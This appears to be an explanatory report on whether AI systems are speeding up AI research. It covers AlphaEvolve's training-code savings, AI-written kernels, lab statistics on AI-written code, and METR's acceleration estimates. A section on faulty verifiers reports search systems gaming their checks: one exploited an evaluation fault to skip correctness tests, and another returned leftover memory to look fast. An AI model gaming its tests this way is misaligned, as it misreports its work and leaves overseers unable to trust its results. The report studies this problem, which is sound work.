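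The claim has hardly been tested in fields where answers are difficult to check. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (2026) surveyed studies in which models train on their own tasks and found that most were in areas with verifiable answers, with little work in areas such as creative writing and scientific hypotheses. DeepSeek's reasoning training improved its scores on general-purpose tasks only marginally, which suggests that skill in mathematics and code may not transfer broadly. In Byrnes's own example, founding a company and making it grow, success or failure does eventually become clear, but this takes years and gives little indication of which of the many decisions were good.

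## AlphaEvolve and other searches for faster training code

Researchers can time a program without needing an answer key, even when it is faster than anything people have written. AI companies have good reason to look for such programs, because training a large model ties up thousands of chips for weeks or months, and even a small saving is worth a lot of money.

The best-known system for finding faster training code is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It uses Gemini, Google's family of language models, to search for better programs. One program it found now speeds up Gemini's own training, so the case bears directly on whether language models have begun to improve themselves.

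### How AlphaEvolve searches

In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), a person defines what counts as a better program and the system searches for one. The person supplies a verifier, which Google calls an evaluator, that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better. The person also supplies a complete starting program, with comments that mark the parts AlphaEvolve may change. This program can be very crude, but it has to run. The person can also add background material, such as equations or research papers.

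The search then repeats a short cycle:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few other programs as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the person's instructions.
3. A Gemini model replies with edits, each made up of a passage of code to find and a passage to put in its place.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program through the verifier. Cheap tests come first, so most faulty programs fail before they reach the expensive ones.
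5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and may become a parent later.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used the fast Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many candidate programs and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to add occasional better ones. Testing a single candidate could take around 100 hours of computing.

If the parent were always the current best program, the search would soon only refine a single idea. The database therefore uses ideas from two older methods. One keeps several populations that evolve separately. The other, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each kind as well as the best overall. The kinds can depend on features such as length or complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

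Gemini's parameters don't change during this cycle. The search results stay in the database, so AlphaEvolve, unlike STaR, is not a form of training. Novikov and colleagues suggest that a natural next step would be to train later Gemini models on these results.

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, worked on a single function of 10 to 20 lines. It needed millions of samples from a language model and did no better with a larger model. AlphaEvolve can work on hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples, and does better with stronger models. The last difference is important for feedback because a better Gemini would not have improved FunSearch.

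The researchers ran an ablation study, removing parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. On a matrix multiplication problem, they tested five changes: always showing the models the original program instead of earlier candidates, leaving out the background context, allowing edits to only one function, stopping the models from revising their own instructions, and using one small model instead of the usual mixture. Each change made the results clearly worse. On a sphere-packing problem, they tested only the first two changes, with similar results.

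Neither problem involved training code. The test of model strength also compared a small model with a mixture, so it doesn't measure how much one generation of Gemini adds to the last. Outside Google, *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that an open-source system of the same type matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, which suggests that the method does not depend on Google's own models.

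### Going past the best human result

AlphaEvolve's mathematical results bear on the claim that imitation has a ceiling. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (square tables of numbers) by the schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen published a method that multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice to 4 × 4 matrices takes 7² = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Earlier methods that used fewer than 49 either worked only in binary arithmetic or could not be applied repeatedly to larger matrices.

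The verifier rounded every entry in a candidate method to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so a method that was only approximately right would fail. AlphaEvolve improved on the best known method for 14 matrix sizes.

Novikov and colleagues also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Some improvements were tiny. In 11 dimensions, for example, the number of equal spheres known to fit around a central one rose from 592 to 593.

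No human text contained the 48-multiplication method, so a language model with a verifier and some surrounding software, which Byrnes counts as part of the model, can go beyond what people know. But AlphaEvolve found the method using tricks like those machine-learning engineers use all the time. Over 15 successful edits, it improved a program that searches for multiplication methods. The edits switched to another standard optimiser, added random noise, and penalised entries that were not close to whole or half numbers.

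The search also stops when it solves its problem or runs out of budget. It beat the human record on particular problems, but that is different from a model training on its own discoveries and getting better at making new ones.

### Savings in Google's own systems

Google's training savings came from a change to a kernel, not from the new multiplication method. A kernel is a small, heavily used program that carries out one operation on an AI chip, and this one multiplies large matrices. The matrices don't fit in the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles. If the tiles are the wrong size, the chip wastes time moving data. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the chip's memory and many details of the surrounding software. Engineers used to find it by running a new search for each shape or writing rules by hand, which was slow and difficult.

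AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing tiles. Google collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel and used half of them to score candidate rules by how fast the kernel ran on real TPUs, Google's AI chips. It kept the other half to test the final rule. The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule, and Novikov and colleagues report that this cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The choice of tile affects the kernel's speed but not the operation it performs, so a candidate could not gain speed by computing the wrong thing.

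The second deployed result concerns Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine with no free memory can't take another job even if half of its processing capacity is idle. Borg ranks the available machines with a scoring rule, and AlphaEvolve found a better one. Let c be the share of a machine's free processing capacity that a job would use, and m the share of its free memory. Then

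score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and a machine with a higher score gets higher priority. If a job would use 20% of both on one machine, the score is −(0.2 + 0.2 + 1 + 1) = −2.4. If it would use 10% of the free processing capacity and 40% of the free memory on another, the score is −(0.1 + 0.4 + 4 + 0.25) = −4.75. The first machine ranks higher because the job would leave the second short of memory while much of its processing capacity stayed idle.

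Google tested the rule in a simulator, then deployed it across its fleet. Measurements after deployment confirmed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. By May 2025 the rule had been in use for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

The other two results are weaker evidence of feedback. FlashAttention is a common kernel for the operation that lets a language model relate tokens to one another. AlphaEvolve sped it up by up to 32.5% and the code around it by 15%, but this was a version that runs a finished model on GPUs, so the gains do not make training faster. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from a circuit that multiplies matrices in a TPU. The change went into an upcoming chip, but standard design software found the same improvement at a later stage, so the chip would probably have been just as good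 without AlphaEvolve.

| Target | Reported gain | Deployment | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for scheduling jobs | 0.7% of fleet compute recovered | Whole fleet | Google's measurements after deployment |
| Tiling rule for a Gemini kernel | Kernel 23% faster, training time down 1% | In production | Google's tests on unseen matrix shapes |
| FlashAttention on GPUs | Up to 32.5% faster | None reported | Random inputs, then human experts |
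| TPU arithmetic circuit | Unnecessary bits removed | Integrated into an upcoming TPU | Google's chip designers |

All of these figures come from Google, and outsiders can't check them because they don't have access to the necessary systems. Of the four, the scheduler has the best evidence because Google measured the saving across its machines after the change. Novikov and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at the 1% figure for the kernel.

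Google's later reports describe more uses of AlphaEvolve but give no new figure for Gemini's training time. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, December 2025) repeated the earlier figures of 23%, 1% and 0.7%. The following May, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. The system had also taken two days to find better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache, a small store of frequently used data, when earlier work had taken people months. It also cut a measure of redundant writing to storage by 20% in Spanner, Google's database system.

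The same update reported much larger gains at other companies. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made the training and running of its molecular models about four times faster. Gemini's gain was only 1%, probably because Google's engineers had already spent years on their training code. Frontier laboratories tend to have the least inefficiency left to remove, even though they would benefit most from faster training.

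### How much a 1% saving is worth

Google has not said how much of Gemini's training time the kernel takes up, but its two published figures imply a rough answer. If 23% faster means 1.23 times the speed, each call to the kernel takes 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of its old time, which saves 18.7%. Let f be the kernel's share of total training time before the change. Then

0.187 × f = 0.01, so f ≈ 5.3%.

Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have saved only about 5% of training time. This estimate is rough because Google's 1% is rounded. If the real saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel took up between about 3% and 8% of training time.

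Further work on the same kernel would save less each time. A second speed-up of 23% would save 0.81% of the original training time, and a third would save 0.66%. The total saving would stay below 5.3% however many speed-ups followed, just as the optimising compiler's gains approached a limit. To keep saving 1% at a time, AlphaEvolve would have to move on to other parts of the training code, where the possible savings are also limited.

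Another way to judge the saving is to compare it with the normal pace of improvement. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Suppose it grows threefold each year. The time it normally takes to gain 1% is then

365 × ln(1/0.99) / ln 3 ≈ 3.3 days.

If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the saving equals 1.6 days of progress. At either rate, the new tiling rule brought Gemini's training to its new level of efficiency less than a week earlier than the usual improvements would have. Six such savings in a year, each in a different part of the code, would add up to about 6%, or some 20 days of progress at the slower rate.

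The gain from the scheduling rule is of similar size. A fleet that doubles every year grows by 0.7% in less than four days. The recovered capacity is also spread over everything Google runs, so only part of it goes to AI development.

These comparisons leave out engineers' time, which may be the more valuable saving. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise the kernel from several months to days. Google DeepMind's announcement, published the same week, gives the original time as weeks. Either reduction would be large for the people who write kernels, but neither document gives a count of hours or an estimate of how much of Google's AI research was waiting for such work.

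### Whether the loop closes

In a full loop, Gemini would help find a better kernel, the kernel would speed up training, faster training would lead to a better Gemini, and the better Gemini would improve AlphaEvolve. Google has documented the first two steps. It could use the 1% saving to finish the same training run slightly sooner or to train slightly longer, but either way the effect on the finished model would probably be too small to detect.

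The ablation with the small model supports the last step, that better models improve the search, but only on one mathematical problem. A more direct test would run successive Gemini models on the same set of kernels with the same budget. Google's published accounts of AlphaEvolve don't include one. Even if a later Gemini did make AlphaEvolve much better, nearly all of the improvement would come from the extra chips, data and human research that went into the model, not from the tiling rule.

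So far, the faster kernel resembles the single bond in Yudkowsky's parable. Google will benefit for as long as it uses the kernel, but no public evidence shows that the saving has led to further savings Google would not otherwise have found.

Each turn of the feedback loop also takes a long time. Novikov and colleagues call the current gains "moderate" and estimate that they take months to feed back into the next version of AlphaEvolve. The search accounts for a small part of that time. The kernel search took days, and Klarna's search, which tested nearly 6,000 programs, took three weeks. A company still has to check and deploy the result and then train a new model, so the next Gemini would arrive only slightly earlier if the search were instantaneous.

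Google has had time to repeat the cycle several times since May 2025. It may have good commercial reasons not to publish new savings, so its silence doesn't mean they have stopped. But without figures from successive versions, nobody outside the company can tell whether each cycle saves more than the last.

People still do much of the work in each round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically provides the verifier. When Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026, it still required two inputs, a starting program and a verifier, according to Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. A director at the software company JetBrains told them that engineers there are still responsible for the benchmark, the review and the decision to release.

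Some verifiers are easy to write, but others take a lot of expert work. Google reported that it could set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. But the mathematicians Javier Gómez Serrano and Terence Tao had suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised on how to formulate them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used the system, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide it to valid solutions. They often realized what they should have asked for only after seeing what AlphaEvolve did with their first attempt.

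Under Byrnes's distinction between a tool and an autonomous researcher, AlphaEvolve is a tool. It found inventive ways to reach a goal, but people chose the goal, decided what counted as success and used the result. The human share of the work could shrink quickly for kernels, though, because a slow program known to be correct already defines what a faster one must compute. Software can therefore generate the tests, as it does in some newer systems.

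### Other AI-written kernels

*MaxKernel* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which several language-model agents write TPU kernels. One agent writes tests from the slow reference program. The system then freezes these tests, so the agents that write the kernel can't make their task easier by changing them. Other agents plan an optimisation, write the code, repair errors, adjust settings such as tile sizes, and measure where the chip loses time. The system uses these measurements in the next plan.

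The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro on 50 kernel tasks and compared the results with code from the standard compiler. They counted any kernel slower than the compiler's version as equally fast, and averaged the speed-ups using the geometric mean, the usual average for ratios.

| Method | Correct kernels | Faster than the compiler | Average speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 direct attempts | 10 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 1.08× |
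| One run of the agents (median of five) | 48 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 1.39× |
| Best of five runs | 50 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 1.62× |

Feedback from the compiler and the chip evidently mattered a great deal, since without it the same model produced a correct kernel for only a fifth of the tasks. The best of five runs failed to beat the compiler on 16 tasks. On the 34 where it succeeded, these figures imply an average speedup of about 2×.

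On the eight tasks for which experts had already written kernels by hand, MaxKernel's average speed-up was 2.32×, compared with 2.02× for the experts' kernels. Two months earlier, *JAXBench* (2026), which introduced the benchmark, had reported a lower speed-up for its best agent than for hand-tuned kernels, 1.60× compared with 2.08× on eight tasks. The agent also found no correct kernel for two kinds of attention. It used Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, with a budget of 144 samples, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the model itself contributed.

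The agents' lead over human experts is also fragile, because a single kernel could account for it. With eight kernels, being three times as fast as the expert on just one would raise the agents' geometric mean by about 15%, which is the whole gap between 2.02× and 2.32×. Something close to this happened in *JAXBench*. On a sparse-attention kernel, the agent reached 2.81×, but the human version was tuned for a different pattern of data from the one in the test and ran more slowly than the compiler's code. On ordinary FlashAttention, the expert's kernel reached 3.91× and the agent's 2.67×.

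Meta has put a similar system into production. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that it sped up the company's workloads by between 1.25 and 17 times and cut development time from weeks to hours. The kernels passed correctness checks in all 480 tested combinations of operation and chip. Some of these chips are Meta's own designs and did not appear in the language models' training data, so the system had to rely on a store of reference material and trial and error. This is further evidence that language models can do useful work on subjects their training text did not cover. However, the models that Meta sped up retrieve and rank content for its users, so making them faster does not help to train a better language model.

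### When the verifier is faulty

A search that tests thousands of programs has thousands of chances to find a fault in the verifier, and it will keep any program that gets a high score by exploiting one. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's GPUs. The company claimed that many were 10 to 100 times faster than standard code. When outside programmers ran the kernels, some of the gains disappeared. Sakana AI acknowledged that its system had exploited a fault in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and it revised its claims.

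Such faults are easy to overlook. For example, if the test program has just computed the right answer and left it in memory, a kernel can return the contents of that memory without computing anything, and it will look both correct and extremely fast. *AgentDiscover* (2026), which describes a more recent search system, reports that the original verifier for one of its signal-processing tasks also allowed this sort of cheating. The paper excludes that verifier's scores and reports new runs of all the rival systems with a corrected version.

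Wang and colleagues froze the tests so that agents couldn't edit them, but this doesn't fix tests that were already weak. Their system accepts a kernel if its output matches the reference to within about 1%, with a tolerance up to ten times looser for some tasks. Some tolerance is unavoidable because these chips round numbers, but it may also let a kernel gain speed by being less precise than a training run needs.

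Code is much less likely to succeed by accident in deployment than on a benchmark. Google can measure whether its machines complete more jobs, and a kernel that returned wrong answers would soon damage the model being trained. The 0.7% that Google recovered is therefore better evidence than a 100-fold speed-up on a benchmark, even though it is much smaller. Together with the tiling rule, it shows that language models can improve code that skilled engineers had already optimised, and that some of the benefit goes back into building language models.

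We can't tell from a deployed saving what would have happened without the AI system. Google's engineers might have found a similar tiling rule a few months later, or might have spent those months on something more valuable. Companies also choose which successes to announce, and their announcements leave out the kernels for which the search found nothing. Controlled tests avoid both problems by giving every model the same task and reporting the failures too, as Anthropic does when it asks each new model to speed up the same training program.

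## What AI laboratories report about AI-written code and research

Language models help with AI development mostly in the daily work of the companies that build them, where nobody runs controlled tests. Outsiders know about this work mainly from the companies' own records, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published many more of these since mid-2026. Each company chooses which figures to collect and release, and sells the models they describe.

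### The share and the amount of code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives the fullest account of AI-written code. The company attributed to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code that its staff merged into its shared codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, a tool that lets the model edit and run programs itself.

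The 80% is probably a low estimate. Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's lines, and the rest includes code that ordinary programs generated. The company's leaders have said 90% or more, but that figure includes scripts and experimental code. Google has put the AI-generated share of its new code at 75%, up from 50%. New code and merged code may be different, so the companies' shares are not directly comparable.

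Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged 8 times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years of flat output. If Claude wrote 80% of the larger total, the other 20% is 8 × 0.2 = 1.6 times the 2024 amount. If Claude wrote 90%, the rest is 0.8 times that amount. Either way, most of Claude's code was in addition to the 2024 volume. This calculation is rough because Claude's share of the typical engineer's code may differ from its share of the whole company's.

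Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. Anthropic's example is a set of more than 800 fixes that Claude produced in April 2026, which made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Since nobody would have done it without Claude, Anthropic gained the value of the fixes rather than four years of saved time.

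Anthropic says that the 8× figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. The company does not reward staff for writing more lines, so they have little reason to pad their code, but a model may still use more lines than a person to do the same job. Anthropic judges quality partly by staff opinion, which is divided. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

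It also has a Claude model judge whether each coding session succeeded without corrections from the user. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A judge from the same family of models may overlook the same mistakes as the model it is judging, and the rate can also change when staff ask for different things.

### From more code to more research

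Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much more research gets done when code output rises eightfold. He assumed that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025 and applied standard economic models. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done. Kwa presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree.

The answer depends on whether extra code can stand in for the rest of a researcher's work, such as reading, thinking and talking to colleagues. Suppose coding used to take up a share c of the work and is now s times as fast. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, each unit of research takes (1 − c) + c/s as long as before, so output rises by a factor of

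1 / ((1 − c) + c/s).

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to work out how much a program gains when only part of it runs faster. But code can sometimes replace other work. A researcher might run ten quick experiments instead of spending a day deciding which one to run. A common formula in economics for inputs that can partly replace each other gives a gain of sᶜ. For coding that is eight times as fast, the two formulas give:

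| Share of work that was coding (c) | Fixed proportions | Code can partly replace other work |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3× | 1.7× |
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.8× |
| 75% | 2.9× | 4.8× |

With the more generous formula, research output at least doubles if coding was a third or more of the job. With fixed proportions and a job that was half coding, even instant coding would at most double research output. In the discussion of Kwa's note, one reader pointed out that the amount of code could then at most double too, if people spent their time well, because they would have no use for more.

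An eightfold rise may therefore mean that researchers are using code in place of other work, which supports Kwa's conclusion. Or it may mean that much of the new code is worth little, which undermines his assumption that its quality has not changed. If a new line is worth half as much as an old one, s falls from 8 to 4, and the 2.8× in the table falls to 2×. Another reader described the same problem in product development: when code is easier to produce, a team can test more ideas, but it finds good ones about as often as before.

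### Between merged code and a better model

Code improves a model only if several other steps also succeed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the main ones. Researchers design a possible improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the software to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour, and add the ideas that work to a main training run. A failure at any step can delay all the others.

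Code review now holds up work at Anthropic, which reports that its staff can't review code as fast as Claude helps to produce it. Claude also reviews every proposed change, and Anthropic estimates that these automatic reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai. Staff also come up with many more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

The next limit is the supply of chips. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grew over the same period, but the company's computing power also grew a lot, so the record doesn't show how many of the extra experiments were due to Codex.

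A model could write all of a laboratory's code and still make little difference to how quickly the laboratory's models improve. Suppose a laboratory can now write code for eight times as many experiments, but can review only twice as many and has chips for only one and a half times as many. It will complete one and a half times as many experiments, whatever share of the code a model wrote. Progress will probably rise by less than that, because a laboratory tends to run its most promising experiments first.

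Researchers have measured a gap of this kind in ordinary software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. An AI laboratory may keep more of the gain, since much of its code serves its own researchers and doesn't need to find customers. But unlike most software developers, those researchers may have to wait for thousands of chips to find out whether an idea works.

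### What staff say about their own speed

Companies can skip these steps by asking researchers how much more they get done with AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams about Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time. It asked how their output compared with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much.

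The wording excludes jobs like the 800 fixes, so the answer is more useful. But Anthropic expects that the real uplift was somewhat lower. It notes that many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases, and that METR has found developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic relied mainly on an earlier survey of 16 employees in the automated research section of its February 2026 risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, the framing may have influenced the answers, and people are known to be poorly calibrated on such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before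 automating all of it.

Later answers were much higher. In informal Slack polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model in October 2026 estimated that it made them around 12 times as productive on average as they were without AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with another model, Mythos 5. But METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

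METR treated the polls of staff as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff had answered with little effort, and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company, since people who write code 12 times as fast may still be waiting for the same chips. Staff may also remember the tasks where AI helped most and forget the hours they spent on other work or on correcting the model.

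Polls and usage records still show that researchers use the models all day, that they hand over larger tasks than they did a year ago, and where work gets stuck. If a company asks the same people the same question every few months, the trend may be informative even if every answer is too high, as long as people exaggerate by about the same amount each time. But nobody has observed what these researchers would have done in the same month without AI, and their own sense of it probably becomes less accurate over time. One Anthropic employee, for example, had not written any code by hand for about five months. Estimating what they would have done without AI requires experiments in which people or models do the same task under different conditions.

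An OpenAI record that doesn't depend on anyone's estimate shows that its researchers now post fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels. The company knows of no other human-run channel where these requests have gone instead. Attendance also fell in 2026 at several teams' regular sessions for help with failed experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers seem to get this help from coding agents instead, which frees their colleagues' time as well as their own.

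### Measuring who does the research

Byrnes's distinction between a tool and an autonomous researcher depends on who makes the research decisions, and lines of code and hours saved are weak evidence of that. To track this more directly, Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, divided the work of a frontier laboratory into more than sixty tasks and rated each one from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Epoch describes the list as a first attempt and has asked for corrections. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since used parts of the scheme.

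In September 2026 Anthropic introduced its R&D Automation Index, which applies the scale to the company's own work. At level 0, AI plays no part. At level 3 ("collaborates"), AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction. At level 4 ("leads"), it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no person involved. Anjaly Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* (2026) that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and no area the company measured had reached level 5.

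These figures imply that at least 64% of the work was at level 3, where people still direct the model closely. Even at level 4, the word "leads" can mislead, because a person still decides what to ask for and watches over the result. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* changes "leads" to "drives" in its headline, which could suggest that Claude decides where the research goes.

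The index also has weaknesses as a measurement. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. A model may rate a similar model's work too generously, and if the company used a newer rater in August than in February, the change of rater could explain part of the rise. The count can also jump even if the underlying improvement is steady. If many tasks were just below level 4 in February, a modest improvement would move all of them into the 26%. Anthropic plans to bring outside evaluators into the company to monitor its key metrics, and they could check a sample of the ratings.

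The index measures who carries out a task, but not how much faster the company improves its models as a result. Automating a task to level 4 can save hardly any time if people used to do it while they waited for an experiment to finish.

In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as a model that had helped to create itself, because engineers had used early versions to debug its training and manage its deployment. This is feedback in the weak sense that Karpathy and Musk mean, but OpenAI's description includes no measure of how strong it was. In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

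OpenAI reported how much its researchers use coding agents. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000 worth. Agents in the research organisation were running for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than 1 before June.

An agent's workday measures only how long the agent ran. An agent may take eight hours on a task a person could finish in one, or much less time than a person would need. Several agents may also try the same task, with the researcher keeping the best attempt. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands over to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. "Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build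 infrastructure or manage projects.

OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks that researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July 2026. But more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours required human intervention at least once. The analysis also leaves out cases where the classifier couldn't determine the result, and these may well be harder or vaguer than the rest.

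High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because a plan is much shorter than the code that carries it out. OpenAI gives clearer evidence by stating directly that people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to follow up, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### Whether models are improving faster

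To find out whether AI help is speeding up progress, Anthropic tracks its models' scores over time on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. A statistical method estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so that models tested on different benchmarks can go on the same scale. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it can also combine public benchmarks with a company's internal ones.

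Anthropic then compares the slope of its best models' scores before and after a chosen date. The acceleration is the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one, and it depends heavily on the date. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April 2026, splitting the scores at Claude Opus 4.5 gave growth of 15.5 points a year before the split and 28.8 after, a ratio of about 1.9. Splitting them at the next model, Opus 4.6, gave 15.7 and 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. With the later split, almost all of the second slope comes from a single unusually strong model.

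A steeper slope also doesn't show what caused it. According to the same notes, Anthropic credited the rise at Mythos Preview to human research, not AI's help. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), also from April, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and traced it to reasoning models. The training methods behind those models would have raised the scores even if people had written all the code.

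By September the estimates had become more definite. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report on the model's tests published with its release, Anthropic found no sustained AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress. It did estimate a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). In the card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, it estimated 1.7 times.

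METR published an outside assessment on 5 November 2026. Over eleven weeks, its researchers had studied Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees. Their best estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The benchmark index alone gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That figure is higher than the estimate in the Haiku 5.5 card because METR included newer, unreleased models.

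According to Infobae, METR's central estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though METR stresses that this number is very uncertain. If the company's pace rose to 1.9 times its old level and 80% of the increase came from AI, the pace without AI would be about 1.18 times the old one. AI would then have multiplied the pace by 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. So Anthropic's finding that AI had not doubled the pace is compatible with METR's central estimates. It fits less well with the top of the confidence interval, 2.8 times the old pace, where the same calculation gives a factor of just over 2.

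People who have read the evidence disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, thinks it looks as though the company already has. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also judged that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 understated the acceleration under way at the time.

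METR's estimate deserves more weight than the staff polls because it starts from what the models can do. Its researchers also had not expected a large acceleration, so they were not trying to confirm a view they already held. But the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and reinforcement learning improves those tasks most readily, so the index may exaggerate the improvement in other kinds of work. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. The models' scores can't be used to separate AI's help from better ideas by the staff, so the 80% depends much more on judgment than the 1.9 does.

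METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. But Anthropic could still have kept adding chips at the old rate while AI helped it use them better. Self-sustaining acceleration requires progress to speed up without any growth in outside inputs, so METR's finding is not yet evidence of it.

Outsiders can't check much of the argument, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.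 He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

METR's findings on who does the research match the companies' own descriptions. Anthropic told METR that AI was speeding up its work mainly by assisting people and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far. METR saw some signs that such contributions would soon play a larger role. According to McCandlish's summary, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

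## Controlled tests of AI systems on AI research tasks

Unlike company records, controlled tests can show what a model does alone, and several now cover parts of AI research. In some, the model only has to make a given program faster, and its score depends on the running time. In others, it has to answer a question that took researchers months, and only experts can judge the answer.

### Speeding up a small training program

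Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model a program that trains a small language model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In each attempt, the model repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. The score is the original training time divided by the training time of the fastest version that passes all the correctness checks, and Anthropic averages the scores over many attempts.

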